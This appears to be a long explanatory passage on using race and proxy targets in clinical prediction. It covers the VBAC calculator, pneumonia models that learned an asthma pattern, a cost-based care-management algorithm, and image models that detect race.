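In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (2023), Manski, John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani conclude that patients of every race benefit when doctors consider race along with everything else they can observe.

Suppose that treating a patient costs c, counting side effects and inconvenience as well as money, and brings a benefit b if the patient would otherwise have become ill. For a patient with risk p, the expected gain from treatment is

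gain = p × b − c

This is positive when p is greater than c/b, so c/b is the right decision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2%, and two racial groups of equal size have identical test results but risks of 3% and 1.5%. A doctor who ignores race sees an average risk of 2.25% and treats everyone. A doctor who uses race treats only the first group, which is no worse off, and spares the second a treatment that would on average have done it more harm than good.

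The result is general. A doctor who knows a patient's race can always make the same decision as one who doesn't, and will depart from it only when the group's own risk makes another decision better, so no group can lose on average. The argument doesn't depend on why the risks differ, so its supporters regard an association as enough. A doctor needs to know the cause to prevent the difference, but can decide whom to treat from a correct frequency alone. *Are Race-Based Medical Algorithms Scapegoats?*, an opinion piece by the vascular surgeon Dinerstein, puts this bluntly as a professional duty: "my duty to my patient is predictive accuracy".

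Coots, Sharad Goel of Harvard and their colleagues use the same reasoning against equalising treatment. They examined a lung cancer calculator using data from a large screening trial. At the recommended threshold of 2%, it selected 62% of White participants for a scan, 74% of Black participants, 36% of Hispanic participants and 35% of Asian participants. To bring every group to 62%, doctors would have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with a risk of only 1.2% and refuse Black people unless their risk exceeded about 2.6%. Equalising the share of missed cancers would require similar thresholds, from 1.1% for Hispanic people to 2.3% for Black people. Either policy would deny scans to some Black people who would benefit and give scans to some Asian and Hispanic people who would not.

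Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, adds that different kinds of equality often cannot be achieved together. If a treatment works better in one group than another, giving it to both at equal rates produces unequal health. Anyone who objects to a calculator as inequitable therefore has to say which kind of equality they want.

### Replies to the welfare argument

The proof assumes that the doctor knows the true risk for the patient's group. But the doctor has only an estimate, sometimes based on few people, and a racial label that may be wrong. Were and colleagues note that American administrative databases record race less accurately for patients who are not White, and that the categories change. The federal government, for example, recently added one for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. A mislabeled patient gets another group's risk, and these errors fall mostly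 on the people the adjustment is meant to help. An imperfect label can still improve the average prediction, so these problems weaken the argument but don't defeat it. They count most against elaborate uses of race, such as the PCE's separate formulas.

A more serious objection is that the frequencies may reflect past injustice. Coots and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to using race, give the example of a heart association score that predicts death in hospital from heart failure and helps doctors decide who needs intensive care. The score gives Black patients a lower risk because fewer of those in its data died. One possible reason is that patients who already had a cardiologist got into specialist care more easily, and fewer Black patients had one. The Black patients who did get in may have been unusually well cared for. At a hospital serving poor patients, the score could then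 understate a Black patient's risk and lead doctors to withhold intensive care from someone who needs it. The association was accurate where researchers found it, but nobody can tell where else it will hold without knowing its cause.

Whether a model should include race also depends on how its prediction is used. Basu (2023), in *Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities*, ran simulations in which race had no biological effect and stood only for circumstances outside a person's control. Leaving race out worsened inequity in models that diagnose an existing disease or direct help to the people with the worst prospects. Including it could worsen inequity in models that allocate a scarce resource to those who will do best with it, such as the patients likely to live longest with a new kidney. By that test, there is a good case for using race in the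 colorectal model, because a higher predicted risk brings closer follow-up. The case is weaker for the surgical calculator if surgeons use a high risk as a reason not to operate.

The gains may also be small, as the earlier diabetes example suggested. Coots and colleagues found that 94% of about 18,000 people got the same screening advice with and without race, and that using race raised the total benefit, relative to no screening at all, by only 0.2%. Screening is worthwhile from a risk of 1.5%, which implies that finding a case is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. Screening the White patient in that example, whose true risk of 1.3% is below this threshold, therefore loses on average only 13% of the cost of one blood test.

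The welfare case for using race is much stronger for FRAX than for diabetes screening, provided that FRAX's race factor of 0.43 is still correct. Treating the Black woman whose true fracture risk is 1.7%, when the threshold is 3%, wastes about 43% of the cost of treatment that may last years.

The calculation of these gains leaves out some potential harms. Using race may stigmatise patients or encourage doctors to believe in biological races, and Coots and colleagues accept that these harms remain an open question. Some patients may also trust a doctor less on learning that a calculator used their race. When the gain is 0.2%, about one patient in 500 refusing a worthwhile test for this reason would cancel it. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the gain is small enough for the possibility to matter. Manski's 2025 argument that economists should count people's preferences about equity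 as part of welfare leaves room for such concerns. If enough patients would accept slightly worse predictions to avoid having doctors classify them by race, a welfare calculation that ignores this preference is incomplete.

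## Birth after caesarean and pneumonia: predictions shaped by past care

A patient's risk often depends partly on what the doctor decides, but supporters of the welfare argument treat it as settled beforehand. Whether a woman gives birth vaginally depends partly on how long her doctors will wait, and whether a patient survives pneumonia depends partly on how soon doctors treat it. A model fitted to old records therefore reflects the care those patients received as well as the patients themselves. This happened with a calculator for birth after a caesarean, which used race, and with a group of pneumonia models, which did not.

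### The 2007 caesarean calculator

A woman who has had one caesarean can often choose between a planned repeat caesarean and an attempt at labour. If labour succeeds, she has a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC), which avoids surgery and lowers the risk of complications in later pregnancies. If it fails, she has an unplanned caesarean, which is riskier than a planned one. Her chance of success therefore matters, but so do her own wishes, since both options may be safe.

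In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a research group funded by the US National Institutes of Health, published a way to estimate that chance at the first prenatal visit. According to *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007), the data came from women who had attempted labour at 19 academic centres over four years. The user adds up points, which Medical Algorithms' *Vaginal birth after cesarean calculator* lists as follows.

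| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Age in years | 19.57 − 0.391 × age |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 45 − 0.6 × BMI |
| Not African American | 7 |
| Not Hispanic | 7 |
| Vaginal birth since the caesarean | 10 |
| Previous vaginal birth | 9 |
| First caesarean not due to stalled labour | 6 |

For a total s between 38 and 55, the percentage chance of success is −65.98 + 2.619s − 0.002847s².

Two 28-year-old women each have a BMI of 25, had a caesarean because labour stalled, and have never given birth vaginally. Each gets 8.6 points for age and 30 for BMI. If the first woman is neither Black nor Hispanic, she gets another 14, for a total of 52.6 points and a 64% chance of success. If the second is Black or Hispanic, she gets only 7 more, for a total of 45.6 points and a 48% chance. The 7-point difference is equivalent to 18 years of age or almost 12 points of BMI. Kimani (2024), in *Reexamining the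 use of race in medical algorithms*, gives similar sample scores, 64.5% and 48.2%, and notes that most countries using the tool have a version without race.

Consumer Reports points out that being married and having private insurance also predicted success in the underlying study, but the developers left both out and kept race and ethnicity. If they kept race for accuracy, they had the same reason to consider marital status and insurance. They may instead have thought that social circumstances had no place in a medical calculator, but then it is hard to see why they kept race, unless they took it to be biological.

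### How a low score can discourage an attempt

The calculator was meant to inform a conversation, but some clinics used it as a rule. The network had found that women who attempted labour with a score below 60% had complications twice as often as women with similar scores who planned a repeat caesarean. The absolute risks were small, but 60% became a natural decision threshold.

Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Racism*, interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four American sites in 2019 and 2020, and recorded 14 prenatal visits. An obstetrician at one site described a policy of offering an attempt at labour only to women who scored above 63%. Of the two women in the example, only the first would have qualified there. A Black patient with a score of 25% recalled that her obstetrician went straight to scheduling a caesarean, and explained the score only when she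 pressed for reasons. Another patient, with a Hispanic mother and a White father, scored 40% or 56% depending on which box the doctor ticked, and the doctor suggested White. A Black patient with a score of 12% had a successful vaginal birth after her obstetrician defended the plan to a doubtful colleague.

These accounts show that clinicians sometimes used the score to discourage women, but not how often. Only four of the patients identified simply as Black, and most of the data came from two Californian hospitals that had no cutoff. Rubashkin and colleagues also cite a national survey of nurse-midwives in which 40% reported that the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and another 21% reported cutoffs that prohibited or discouraged an attempt.

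In *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, a briefing for New York City's health department, Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues warn that including race can create a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a doctor talks a woman out of attempting labour, she has another caesarean, and vaginal births stay rare among women like her. But the calculator predicts success only among women who try, so her case leaves the prediction untested rather than confirmed. A low prediction could more directly help bring about failure if she does try and the staff, expecting her to fail, turn to surgery sooner.

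The second possibility is harder to study. Foley, Blee and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*, found that when labour failed, doctors blamed "maternal status" more often for Black patients than for White ones. The category covers anything from a ruptured uterus to exhaustion or a wish to stop. Foley and colleagues suspect that bias may affect how long staff let a labour continue, but they did not measure it.

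### The 2021 version

The network replaced the calculator in 2021. The new one drops race and ethnicity, adds drug treatment for chronic hypertension, and uses height and weight separately in place of BMI. Medical Algorithms' *Model of Grobman et al for predicting vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* gives the coefficients, with height in centimetres and weight in kilograms:

X = 0.056 × height − 0.024 × weight − 0.023 × age − 0.597 [if labour stalled] + 0.868 [if vaginal birth only before the caesarean] + 1.869 [if vaginal birth since] − 0.966 [if treated for hypertension] − 5.952

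The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−X)). If both women in the example are 163 cm tall and weigh 66.4 kg, X is 0.34 and each has a 58% chance. As with the kidney equation, the new result falls between the two old ones. At the clinic with the 63% cutoff, the White woman would no longer be allowed to try a vaginal birth, and the Black woman still would not be, so the effect of removing race depends on whether clinics keep their old thresholds. If either woman were being treated for hypertension, her predicted chance would fall to 35%. Hypertension is more common among Black women, so average scores may still differ somewhat between groups, but the equation lowers the score only for women who have the condition.

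The AUC was 0.75 in the network's data both before and after race was removed. The network also found close agreement between predicted and observed success across 11,687 births, 74% of them vaginal. But overall agreement can hide errors within groups, as it did for colorectal cancer. Those births also came from the same registry as the original data.

Outside tests of the new calculator have been small but favourable. *Validation of a new calculator* reports an AUC of 0.71 for the old version and 0.74 for the new one among 225 patients. For the 83 who were Black or Hispanic, the average predicted chance of success rose from 60% with the old version to 69% with the new one, while 76% succeeded. With so few patients, that 76% is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so it is compatible with the new calculator's average but not the old one's. Syed, McFadden and colleagues (2026), in *Validation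 of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Calculator*, likewise found similar accuracy overall and better calibration for the new version.

Bervell and colleagues cite a more dramatic comparison, from a review of 302 women's records. Of the Black women who had given birth vaginally, 43.9% would have had an unfavourable score from the old calculator and 12.1% from a race-neutral one. For Hispanic women, the figures were 44.6% and 9.5%. The comparison illustrates the harm, but it includes only women who gave birth vaginally. A calculator that gave every woman a favourable score would do perfectly on this measure, so the calibration results are better evidence for the change.

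The old coefficients also fit recent births poorly. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) reports that attempts at labour succeed nationally for 77.2% of White women, 75.0% of Hispanic women, 71.0% of Asian women and 67.0% of Black women. Differences in age, weight and birth history may explain part of these gaps. But the old calculator made the same deduction for Hispanic women as for Black women, and none for Asian women, who succeed less often than Hispanic women. In the health system that Foley and colleagues studied, Hispanic patients succeeded more often than other patients (77% against 68%).

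### Births after the change

If the race coefficient had been keeping many women from attempting labour, attempts should have risen when it was removed. Hikade and colleagues looked for a rise with an interrupted time series, the method used to study the kidney corrections. They found no change in attempts or in vaginal births, overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. The rate ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.04, where 1 means no change.

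Foley and colleagues found a different result in 1,905 births in a single health system. The odds of attempting labour were 63% higher in the three years after the revision than in the three years before the pandemic, while success among those who tried did not clearly change. But *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* reports that the national VBAC rate had already risen from 10.0% in 2011 to 14.7% in 2021. Unlike the national study's method, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the calculator's effect from such a trend. Black patients in this health system were also more likely than White patients to attempt labour over the whole period (52% against 34%), so the old calculator had hardly prevented them from trying, though it may have discouraged some.

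The national result is the stronger of the two, and it suggests that the coefficient affected fewer decisions than its critics feared. There are other explanations. Some clinicians had stopped using the calculator before 2021 or were entering every patient as White, and others may have kept counselling patients as before. A national average could also miss a large effect at the few clinics with strict cutoffs, where the interviews suggest the harm was greatest.

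### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose layers of weighted sums are very hard for a person to interpret. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one data set a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients.

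The reason was a rule learned by a third kind of model, which produced readable if-then rules. It stated that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors, who thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that they usually sent those who had it straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

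The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers could have dealt with asthma by removing it as an input or by retraining the network without those patients, but they worried that the network had learned other misleading patterns. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment that lowers their death rate, and nobody could look inside the network to check for its effect. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but its asthma coefficient was a single number that people could see and change.

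### Editing a readable model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, to see whether a readable model had to be less accurate. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

It resembles logistic regression, but with a curve in place of each coefficient, so a doctor can inspect a graph of risk against age or temperature. The model also has 10 terms for pairs of inputs, shown as heat maps. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees. Its lead over logistic regression was roughly the same as the neural network's earlier lead of 0.02 on these data, so the model was readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

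The asthma rule appeared again, and an expert can repair it by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The other terms stay as they were, and because each term averages zero across the training patients, deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall. The graphs also showed a lower predicted risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The original project had missed both patterns, so its caution about the neural network was justified. Patients also had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea, presumably because doctors skip the test when a patient looks well.

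Editing the model to remove the asthma pattern will usually make its predictions slightly worse on the old records, because the pattern is real in those records. An evaluator comparing AUCs would therefore prefer the dangerous, unedited model. An expert also has to choose the replacement value, because the records don't supply the right one. Deleting asthma and refitting the model would not be safe, because other inputs correlated with asthma, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect.

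A readable model also helps only if a reader objects to what it contains. The researchers found the asthma rule odd and asked the project's doctors, who could explain where it came from. The caesarean calculator's race coefficient was just as visible, in a short table of points, but it remained in use for 14 years because the people who applied it found it plausible or did not ask what it stood for.

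### Usual care and changed care

Unlike a model trained to predict cost in place of illness, these models predict outcomes that matter. The trouble is that they predict them under the treatment decisions of the past. For a patient with recorded facts x, a model fitted to hospital records estimates

P(death | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(death if given a | x)

Here a is a treatment, P(a | x) is the share of such patients who used to receive it, and the sum runs over all treatments. The sum gives the risk under usual care. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the last factor separately for each option, which is what would happen to this patient if care changed.

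Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma went to intensive care, where 5% died, and 10% went home, where 30% died. Their overall risk of death under usual care is 7.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%). If other patients' risk is 11%, a perfectly calibrated model ranks asthma patients as safer. A hospital that sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 10% would raise asthma patients' risk from 7.5% to 30%. The risk could rise even higher, because the patients doctors used to send home were probably the mildest cases.

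Whether the original model is wrong therefore depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes it as a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen if care continues as before, but one that needs repair before it guides treatment. The welfare argument's formula also needs a repaired model, because p has to be the risk without treatment. Estimating that risk properly would take a trial that assigned treatment at random, but it would be unethical to send asthma patients home for such a trial. The usual alternative is to compare similar patients who received different treatments, which works only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

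The caesarean calculator is closer to what a decision requires because its data include only women who attempted labour, so it estimates the outcome of that option alone. But hospitals manage labour differently, varying in how long they wait and when they operate. Removing race from the calculator did not change this. The MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* page states that the current calculator still describes births between 1999 and 2002, and warns against using it as the only basis for a decision. Rubashkin and colleagues add that the calculator treats every first caesarean as medically necessary, although Black and Hispanic women may have more unnecessary ones.

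An evaluator who checked only for race would have found nothing wrong with the pneumonia model, which is arguably the more dangerous of the two. But its errors would show up in use, because asthma patients sent home would die more often than predicted. The caesarean calculator's errors could be harder to detect. If a low score leads staff to give up on labour sooner, more attempts at vaginal birth will fail, and the low scores will look accurate when a hospital checks them against its own births.

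## The care-management algorithm that predicted cost

The pneumonia models predicted death, which is what doctors wanted to prevent. American health systems have used a commercial algorithm to find patients who need extra care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did not take race as an input, and its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Even so, Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score.

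### Choosing patients for extra care

Many health systems run high-risk care management programmes for people with complex illnesses. The programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, which may prevent a crisis that puts a patient in hospital. Places are scarce because the staff are expensive, so health systems use software to rank patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

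Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the largest of these tools. The news site Government Technology identifies it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, but the researchers had this one's inputs, scores and target, as well as the medical records of the patients it had scored. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

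The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their own doctors to consider enrolment.

### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the same score meant the same average health in both groups, which is a version of sufficiency:

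E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Here R is the score, H is the patient's health in the year the score was meant to predict, and E is the average. The main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

A count of diagnoses depends on what doctors have found and recorded, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Their kidney disease and anaemia were also more severe.

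To estimate how many program places this affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next two patients they would have swapped were equally ill. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure shows the size of the disparity, but it is not a good forecast of what a fairer programme would look like. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict. It also never replaced a healthier White patient with a sicker White one. The models that the researchers trained on other targets produced a smaller change.

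### How a correct cost forecast understates illness

The disparity arose because the hospital's Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. They cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. A smaller share of the spending on their care went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis.

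Suppose that a White patient with H chronic conditions costs k × H a year, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs d less. A perfect cost forecast gives two patients the same score when their costs are equal:

k × H(Black) − d = k × H(White), so H(Black) − H(White) = d / k

Say each condition adds $3,000 to a patient's cost (k), and a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a White patient with the same number of conditions (d). A White patient with four conditions will cost $12,000, and a Black patient with four will cost $10,200. If the programme takes everyone with a forecast of at least $12,000, only the White patient qualifies. The Black patient would need a fifth condition. A more accurate forecast wouldn't help, because both forecasts are already exactly right.

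The real algorithm forecast costs nearly this well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups, and would have passed a check against its own target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that a conventional evaluation of validity would have cleared the model. Comparing average spending would also have been misleading, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540). They were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2.

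An algorithm that is not given a patient's race can still forecast lower spending if its inputs show how much care the patient tends to get, as the previous year's costs and procedures do. A model given only diagnoses would have forecast the same cost for two patients with identical diagnoses, whatever their race.

The study could not establish why less money was spent on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad explanations. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that socioeconomic status and access to insurance play a central role in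 spending differences across the United States. But lack of insurance can't explain the gap at this hospital, because every patient in the study was insured.

### Changing the target

If the choice of target caused the problem, changing the target should reduce it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, using the same method and again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows, for the third of the data kept for testing, how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

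| Model's target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so all three could pass as measures of risk. But the Black share of the top group is nearly twice as high under the model trained on chronic conditions as under the cost model. The chronic-conditions model also captures 41% more of the illness. For a programme meant to help the sickest patients, replacing cost with chronic conditions as the target therefore both improves accuracy and reduces the disparity, which none of the race-free equations in the earlier cases did so clearly.

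The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training process but had the algorithm predict an index that combined cost and health instead of future cost alone. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The change was experimental, and they planned to include it in a later version of the product. On the day the paper appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

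Doctors did little or nothing to correct the algorithm's racial disparity, although they could have done so even with the original scores. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If it had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at the rate it enrolled them, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference well within chance. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same bands, 26.9% would have been Black.

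### Whether cost can be the right target

Predicting cost is reasonable for some purposes. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a stand-in for need from those who want to find expensive patients and reduce spending on them. An insurer setting next year's budget also needs an accurate cost forecast, and adjusting that forecast for unmet need would make the budget wrong.

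Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's choice to predict cost was sensible, since care management aims partly to save money. It was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the 10 most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

The financial argument for predicting total cost is weaker than it seems. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even an insurer that cared only about money should therefore prefer to predict avoidable costs. In the table, predicting avoidable costs captures more of the avoidable spending than predicting total cost does, and it also raises the Black share of the top group by half.

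The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy target. A health system would ideally enrol the patients whose health the programme would improve most, and these may not be the sickest. Estimating that benefit requires comparing similar patients with and without the programme, as with the treatments in the pneumonia example. Obermeyer and colleagues say health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

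Diagnoses also depend on access to care. Coots and colleagues point out that a diabetes model trained to predict whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease could underestimate risk in groups that see doctors less often. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded gap of one condition, and a model trained on recorded conditions would correct only part of it.

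A target that measures benefit can also cause problems. One lung cancer screening model predicts how many years of life a patient would gain from a scan. Coots and colleagues report a concern that the model may give Black patients lower priority because their life expectancy is shorter, for reasons such as income and where they live.

### Targets and inputs

Supporters of race-based prediction can accept the study's findings without giving up their position. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, Manski quotes Obermeyer's later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises developers to focus on what an algorithm predicts rather than which variables it uses. Race may improve the prediction if the target is right, but the playbook warns that an algorithm with a biased proxy target will be biased whatever its inputs. Adding race to the cost algorithm would have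 done little, since its forecasts were already within about 4% of equal accuracy for the two groups.

The choice of inputs can still matter when a model is trained to predict the wrong target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that leaving out an input can improve predictions of the true outcome while worsening predictions of the proxy. In the simplest case, this happens when, among people with the same values for the other inputs, the input is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. For example, if White patients cost more than Black patients with the same diagnoses but are less ill the following year, adding race to a cost model pushes its estimates of need in the wrong direction.

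They tested the idea on synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the hospital's records to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs, race, age and sex, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. The result qualifies the playbook's advice, and leaving out the other inputs gives developers a partial remedy when they have no good record of health to train on.

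In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same synthetic data to find out which patients' illnesses the original score understated. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients by the characteristics that predicted illness. Across all patients, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the observed average of 1.36. But the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high in the four healthier groups.

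This group contained 49% of the Black patients' yearly records and 33% of the White patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score understated illness in very sick patients of both races, and a larger share of Black patients were very sick. Within the group, the score still understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. A score trained to predict health instead of cost showed no detectable racial gap within any group, and only a small one overall.

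Neither analysis independently confirms the 2019 findings, because both used data derived from the same hospital. The manufacturer's national analysis is better evidence that the problem was widespread. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) also found that care-management models trained on a nationally representative American survey inherited a racial bias from the data.

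### Cost and utilisation targets in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train models to predict cost. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), a trade publication, describes an AI model tested on more than 61,000 Medicaid members. Success was measured by the share of the top 5% of future spenders that the model identified. It identified 41% of them, compared with 29% for a standard model.

Kitchen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning*, tested new versions of the Johns Hopkins ACG System, a widely used commercial tool that they help to maintain. Using the records of 350,463 patients, they predicted who would be in the top 5% for cost and who would be hospitalized. They defend these outcomes as "general indicators of clinical risk". The best cost model had an AUC of 0.891. The study did not test fairness, which would have been difficult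 because 47.6% of patients had no recorded race or ethnicity. One of the most important inputs was a very high cost in the previous year. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that this sort of input could make a cost model worse at identifying sick patients.

Hospital use may be a less biased target than total cost. In the 2019 study, Black patients had more hospital stays and emergency visits than White patients but fewer outpatient visits, so a model that predicts hospital stays would not overlook them because they saw fewer specialists. The Veterans Health Administration uses a score that predicts hospital stays and deaths, without race as an input. Yet *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* reports unpublished findings suggesting that the model for deaths identifies too few Black veterans as high risk. The model relies heavily on age, and Black veterans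 die younger. The problem here is the model's inputs rather than its target, so adding race, or whatever it stands in for, might help.

Some developers still use a bias check that the 2019 algorithm would have passed. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes Medicaid models whose developers compared error rates across racial groups for hospital and emergency visits. For cost, they compared predicted with observed spending in each group, which can't show whether equally ill patients cost different amounts.

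California is trying to move away from predicting cost. The state health care department's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) lists a focus on cost and utilisation among the faults of the tools that Medicaid health plans in the state use now. The department's replacement has separate models for harmful events such as medical emergencies, for social risks, and for underuse of care. The underuse models are meant to identify people who are likely to miss care they need, such as someone with a mental health diagnosis who has not refilled a prescription. A cost model would treat that person's low spending as a sign of low risk.

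The department trained the adult and child models on the records of more than 15 million people, and the models' AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. The high-risk tier contains about a quarter of the adults who go on to have one of the predicted outcomes. As of August 2026, the state had not decided how it would require its health plans to use the system. The models rely entirely on insurance claims and enrolment records, so they may still miss a person whose illness no doctor has diagnosed.

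## Image models that detect race and other hidden signals

Developers chose the inputs for the models discussed so far, so critics could list them and ask what each one stood for. A model that reads X-rays takes in tens of thousands of pixels, and training determines which patterns in them affect its predictions. In 2022, researchers showed that those patterns can reveal a patient's race, which radiologists cannot see in the same images. Finding out whether diagnostic models use this information is harder, and the available tests are still crude.

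### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They used three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 when a model trained on one collection was tested on another. Models could also predict race from other types of scan, with an AUC of 0.96 for chest CT, 0.92 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

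The models might have picked up a known physical or medical difference between the groups. To check, the researchers measured how well each such difference predicted race without the image.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
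| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

They also tried to remove the signal. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows, left the AUC at about 0.95. The models could usually detect race from a ninth of the image, and they did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels. After one kind of filtering, they still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Blurring had a larger effect, lowering the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

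These experiments rule out each candidate as the main explanation, but Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of many weak signals remains possible. The clipping may also have left some bone visible. A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well than the other results with ruling out disease as the main explanation, though balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from.

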